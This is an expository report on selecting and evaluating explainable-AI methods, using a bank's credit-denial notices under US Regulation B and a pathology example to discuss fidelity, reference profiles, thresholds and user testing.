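Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the people who need explanations into four roles and suggest methods for each.

| Role | At the bank | Goal | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Team that trains the model | Find and fix faults | Attribution, studies of the model's internal parts |
| Operator | Loan officer | Decide with the help of the model's output | Counterfactuals |
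| Validator | Auditor | Check fairness, robustness and compliance | Attribution, counterfactuals, probes of internal layers |
| Subject | Applicant | Understand or contest the decision | Counterfactuals |

A person's role is only a rough guide to what they want to know. According to this table, applicants should get counterfactuals, but an applicant may want to know why they were refused, and attribution is one way to find out. Dhar and colleagues accept that one person can hold several roles.

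In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) use a questionnaire to ask directly what kind of explanation a person needs. It asks whether the person wants to understand the whole system or one case. For one case, it asks whether they want the model's logic, the features that contributed most, a way to change the decision, or similar cases to compare. Other questions set limits, such as how long the explanation can be, how soon it must arrive, and whether the person may see other people's records.

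The answers go on a "needs card", which an expert compares with an "ID card" for each method. The ID card records facts such as the types of data and model the method works with, whether it needs the training data, and how much its results vary between runs. Researchers would fill in each ID card once, and companies could then reuse it.

Vermeire and colleagues think no general rule exists for matching the two cards. Privacy, for example, may mean hiding the model's logic in one project and hiding other customers' files in another. They want an expert to work out the match for each project and record the reasons, including the chosen method's drawbacks. Their paper describes work in progress, and they had not yet tested the matching with the people who asked for explanations.

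Dembinsky and colleagues advise practitioners to identify the form of explanation, pick the qualities that matter most for their goal, and measure them with several complementary metrics. For practitioners who are in doubt, they put fidelity first for trustworthiness and treat brevity as the most practical concern for readers.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* draws on 82 user studies to offer a guide for deciding what to measure. Researchers list the relevant qualities, find a measure for each, set aside those that need no users, rank the rest by importance, and check the result against their research aims. The ranking matters because users have little time and can't answer 20 questions in five minutes. For the second step of the procedure, the review advises researchers to audit a model before testing it as a decision aid if nobody has established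 how well it performs. The guide still needs testing in practice.

These guides mostly complement one another, but they disagree about who should match the question to the method. Vermeire and colleagues give the job to an expert, while Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, want the system to do it. They argue that each technique answers only some questions and that people express their doubts in ordinary language, yet existing interfaces require someone to choose a technique. Users cannot be expected to have the skill to choose well, so they may get an explanation that does not address their doubt. Vlases and Morrison see the same problem when developers fix the technique in advance, since developers may not know what the user will ask.

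One paper proposes that a language model read the user's question and call a suitable technique. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Flash routes questions about medical images to one of four techniques. The paper doesn't test whether this helps, and it leaves the question of how often users choose badly to future research. It therefore shows that a technique can be mismatched to a question, but not that a language model would cause fewer mismatches. It also points out that two people can ask the same question for different reasons, so the language model may need to ask about the person's goal first. A bank whose applicants ask only two or three kinds of question could avoid the problem more cheaply by listing those questions on the screen.

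### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a refused applicant asks the bank why, and the bank has three attribution methods that run on its model. The scores below are invented, and 1 is the best possible. To measure fidelity, the bank edits refused applications and counts how often the explanation correctly predicts whether the model will still refuse. Half of the edits reverse the decision, so guessing would score 0.5.

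| Criterion | Weight | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 40% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Repeatability | 20% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Simplicity | 20% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Speed | 20% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average | | **0.79** | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Method A has the highest weighted average, although its explanations are no better than guesses. It scores well because it is quick, simple and repeatable, as a method that gives everyone the same reason would be. If the bank raised the weight on fidelity to 45%, method C would narrowly overtake A. But the bank would then be relying on that weight being right, and a slightly faster or simpler version of A might still score highest.

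Dembinsky and colleagues report that some researchers combine scores with a harmonic mean instead, which penalises low scores more heavily, and that the field has no agreed way of combining them. With the weights in the table and a harmonic mean, C scores 0.73, just ahead of A at 0.71. B, the most faithful method, comes last with 0.60 because it is slow.

A minimum of 0.8 for fidelity rules out method A whatever its other scores. Weights are useful for choosing between B and C, because the bank may reasonably accept slightly lower fidelity for a simpler explanation. If the bank sends its letters a day after the decision, speed hardly matters. Without speed, B scores 0.84 and C scores 0.83, which is too close to decide between them, so the bank should test both with users.

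If the applicant instead asks "what should I change?", the third step eliminates all three methods, regardless of weighting. The applicant needs a counterfactual explanation, because acting on the largest attribution may not change the decision.

Because the question has changed, the bank now has to apply the tests for counterfactuals. Dembinsky and colleagues warn against judging a method by a quality it was built to maximise. Many counterfactual methods search for the smallest change, so a good score for closeness to the original application is weak evidence that the advice is useful.

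### Testing the finalists on users

The user test should reproduce what the person will do with the explanation. An applicant who asks "why was I refused?" might use the answer to find mistakes in their file. To test this, the bank could plant an error in fictional applications and give each reader a refusal letter with reasons from method B, reasons from method C, or no reasons. It would then count how many readers in each group find the error. If the users are loan officers, the control group should still see the model's prediction.

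Such tests usually have too few participants. The studies in the healthcare review had 34.5 users on average, and 76 of the 82 tested only one system. Of the purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged this as a limitation. If each person reads one letter and half of the control group finds the planted error, the bank needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. With 17 per group, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 90%.

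The healthcare review recommends that researchers who cannot find enough users interview a few in depth. These interviews are good for discovering why an explanation confuses people, but they cannot show which of two explanations works better.

### How to set a minimum level

The literature offers few thresholds, so the bank has to derive its levels from its own situation.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing each score with that of a random or naive explanation, which gives a lower limit. The naive one is often harder to beat. If late payments are the main reason for 70% of refusals, always giving late payments as the reason is right 70% of the time, so a method that is right 75% of the time adds little. Even a method that clearly beats both may not be good enough for its purpose.

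The consequences of a mistake can show how accurate an explanation method has to be. If a bank sends letters explaining its decisions to the 10,000 people it refuses each year, and 5% give the wrong main reason, 500 people may dispute the wrong thing or try to fix it. The bank might decide that it can tolerate 100 such letters, or 1%. It then has to check enough letters to show that the error rate is below that limit. If it checks 300 at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If it checks only 30 and finds none, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 10%. Before checking, the bank has to decide what counts as a main reason and have a way to establish the right one.

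Some minimum levels depend more on the stakes than on a calculation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) recommend that regulators ask for more evidence as the risk increases. A visual check of the explanations may be enough for software that sorts slides before a pathologist looks at them. Moderate-risk uses should require attributions with fidelity scores, and high-risk uses should require several methods and tests at several hospitals. The proposal gives no numerical thresholds, but it shows that a minimum can include required tests as well as a score.

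The bank should set the required level, whatever its source, before it sees the scores, because afterwards it could easily justify a level that the method it prefers passes. It should also fix the measure's settings in advance, since a different baseline value can change how the methods rank. It should apply the level to each group of applicants separately, because a good average can hide poor explanations for some groups.

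Sometimes no method meets the minimum. Lowering the minimum would only hide the problem, so the bank has to change the model, have a person review the decisions, or tell the user that it has no reliable explanation.

### Credit-denial notices in the United States

American lenders have faced a version of this choice for decades. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues read these rules as a legal requirement of fidelity.

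This sets a minimum standard that the bank's letter must meet, whatever its other qualities. A letter that lists the applicant's income as a reason breaks the rule if the model never used income, even if the letter is clear and satisfying. The interpretation does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or to select the reasons in a particular way.

The rules around these notices have changed recently, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, clarified in 2022 that the duty applies fully to decisions made by complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much other guidance, but the withdrawal did not change the Act or the official interpretation.

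In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule changing Regulation B, in force since July 21, 2026. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group without any intent to discriminate. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and puts new conditions on credit programmes for particular groups. The rule carries out an executive order of April 2025, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretations.

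Shanklin and colleagues report that the 2026 rule kept both the notice requirement and the ban on deliberately treating protected groups differently. One purpose of the notices is therefore still to deter such treatment by making lenders state their reasons. The other purposes are to help applicants improve their position and correct mistakes in their records.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, 2022) proposes a way to find the reasons for refusing an applicant when the model is complex. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would accept. It divides the difference between their scores among the features with Baseline Shapley, which calculates Shapley values with the reference profile as the baseline input. The features with the largest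 shares become the reasons. The scores are log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of default.

Related features can displace other reasons, so Nair and colleagues also switch them together as a group. In their simulated data, one applicant had an 86% chance of default. When features were treated separately, the two largest shares were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31%) and the amount past due (29%), so a notice with two reasons would have described the same problem twice. After grouping, the reasons were late payments (76%) and a short credit history (30%). The shares add up to more than 100% because other features counted in the applicant's favour.

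The reference profile also affects the result. Nair and colleagues accept any reference, but in their illustration they set every feature to its 75th percentile, which gave a default probability of 1.6%. The bank refused anyone above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. In log-odds, that is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the bank's cutoff. About 93% of the difference that the procedure divided up was therefore between the reference and the cutoff, a range in which the bank would have approved the applicant.

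Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting justifies a reference near the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than accepting them, and the applicant needs to know where they fell short of qualifying. The official interpretation also supports this, since one of its examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. But its other example uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a more distant comparison.

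The loan formula shows why the reference matters. If the reference is an applicant with no marks, high debt gets the largest share, so a notice with one reason would list debt, although debt never changes the decision. If the reference is the accepted applicant closest to the threshold, who has high debt, no late payments and a score of 0.4, debt gets 0 and the late payments get the whole difference of 0.5.

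Even among applicants near the line, the choice of comparison group can change the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the credit available on credit cards and other revolving accounts. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the leading reason was the missed payments. When the same applicant, scored by the same model, was compared with narrow passes who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their revolving credit on average, the leading reason was revolving credit use.

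The broad sample is closer to the official example, which uses averages for people who narrowly passed. A bank could still defend the other comparison, so it should choose one in advance and apply it to everyone. Otherwise it could pick whichever reason is less awkward to disclose.

Shanklin and colleagues find less support for the way the procedure divides joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency and credit inquiries act separately.

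| Factor | Share under Baseline Shapley | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If the file had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the score more than correcting either listed factor. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the score would solve this problem, but it would leave out duplicate factors such as the loan formula's two late-payment records.

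The rules do not specify how to divide joint effects, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender can at least calculate both rankings for its past refusals. If the two rankings nearly always produce the same reasons, the choice hardly matters. Where they differ, the lender can have someone review the notice or, if there is room, list the factors from both rankings.

### A developer and a clinician

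A developer looking for faults wants to know what the model has wrongly learned. They can check a suspicious attribution by editing inputs and rerunning the model, so a false lead wastes a few minutes, while a missed fault may do much more harm. The most important minimum is therefore the share of planted faults that the method exposes. Speed also matters, because the developer may want explanations for thousands of cases. Length matters much less than it does in a letter to an applicant. Dhar and colleagues note that developers tend to know little about the subject, so a hospital's development team would still need a doctor to recognise that a highlighted mark has nothing to do with the disease.

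A clinician has to make a decision about one patient and usually can't run experiments on the model. Innani and colleagues list five questions that a pathologist might ask about a model's reading of a tissue slide.

| Question | Suggested methods |
|---|---|
| Where did the model focus? | Heat maps |
| How much did each feature contribute? | Integrated Gradients; SHAP if the features are meaningful, such as cell counts |
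| Does this region really influence the prediction? | Covering or blurring regions and running the model again |
| Why, in clinical terms? | Medical concepts such as gland structure; similar cases |
| What would flip the prediction? | Counterfactuals; similar cases; measures of distance from known cases |

Only the third row tests what drives the prediction, so a heat map alone should not persuade a pathologist that the model relied on the tumour. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least two kinds of attribution and pointing out where they disagree. However, the more faithful methods can take hours per slide, which may be too slow for use, and a fast heat map fails on fidelity.

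The hospital may not need an explanation at all. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by a European cancer society, that considered reliable reference diagnoses, performance and generalisability essential for AI-based tests but merely recommended explainability. On this view, a tool that works in clinical trials can be used without an explanation, as many drugs are used before anyone knows how they work. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, in which explanations matter most for new tools and high-stakes decisions.

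The panel's view is persuasive for deciding whether to adopt a tool, where the average result matters. It is less helpful to a pathologist who disagrees with the tool about one slide. But an explanation helps that pathologist only if it separates right predictions from wrong ones, and the experiments on reliance show that explanations often don't.

### Using a model that is readable in itself

Before a team compares post-hoc methods, it should establish whether a readable model is an option, which is one of the questions in the questionnaire by Vermeire and colleagues. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Rudin's argument that a readable model with comparable performance may be preferable when the stakes are high. Its formula or rules are the model itself, so nobody has to estimate how faithfully they represent it. Likewise, if a decision tree trained directly on the repayment records is as accurate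 as the opaque model, the bank has little reason to deploy the opaque model and then build a surrogate tree to imitate it.

Credit notices are a strong case for readable models. Nair and colleagues show that when a score is the sum of one term per feature, the reasons follow directly. Each feature's contribution is the difference between its term for the applicant and its term for the reference. There are no joint effects, so there is no dispute over how to divide them.

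A reference must still be chosen. Suppose each late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds and each percentage point of credit in use adds 0.02. A refused applicant has three late payments and uses 80% of their credit.

| Accepted reference | Contribution of late payments | Contribution of credit use |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments, 50% of credit used | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Two late payments, no credit used | 0.5 | 1.6 |

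Both references have the same score but lead to opposite main reasons, so readers who see the whole model can still disagree about what to put in the letter.

The usual objection to Rudin's argument is that readable models are less accurate. Whether they are depends on the dataset, and a team can check by training both kinds of model. If the opaque model is one percentage point more accurate, the bank makes 100 more correct decisions for every 10,000 applicants, and it has to weigh that gain against having reasons that are harder to verify. For raw images, the difference in accuracy may be too large to accept, since a short formula over millions of pixels would be neither accurate nor readable.

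As a compromise, Nair and colleagues constrained a neural network so that more late payments or credit inquiries could never lower the predicted risk. On their simulated data, it predicted defaults slightly better than an unconstrained network (AUROC 0.797 against 0.787). The constrained network was still opaque, but it could not lead the bank to tell an applicant that they had too few late payments.

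A readable model may also fail to help its users, as the experiment on apartment prices showed. A bank that chooses a readable model can skip the fidelity tests, but it still has to find out whether its loan officers make better decisions when they see the formula.
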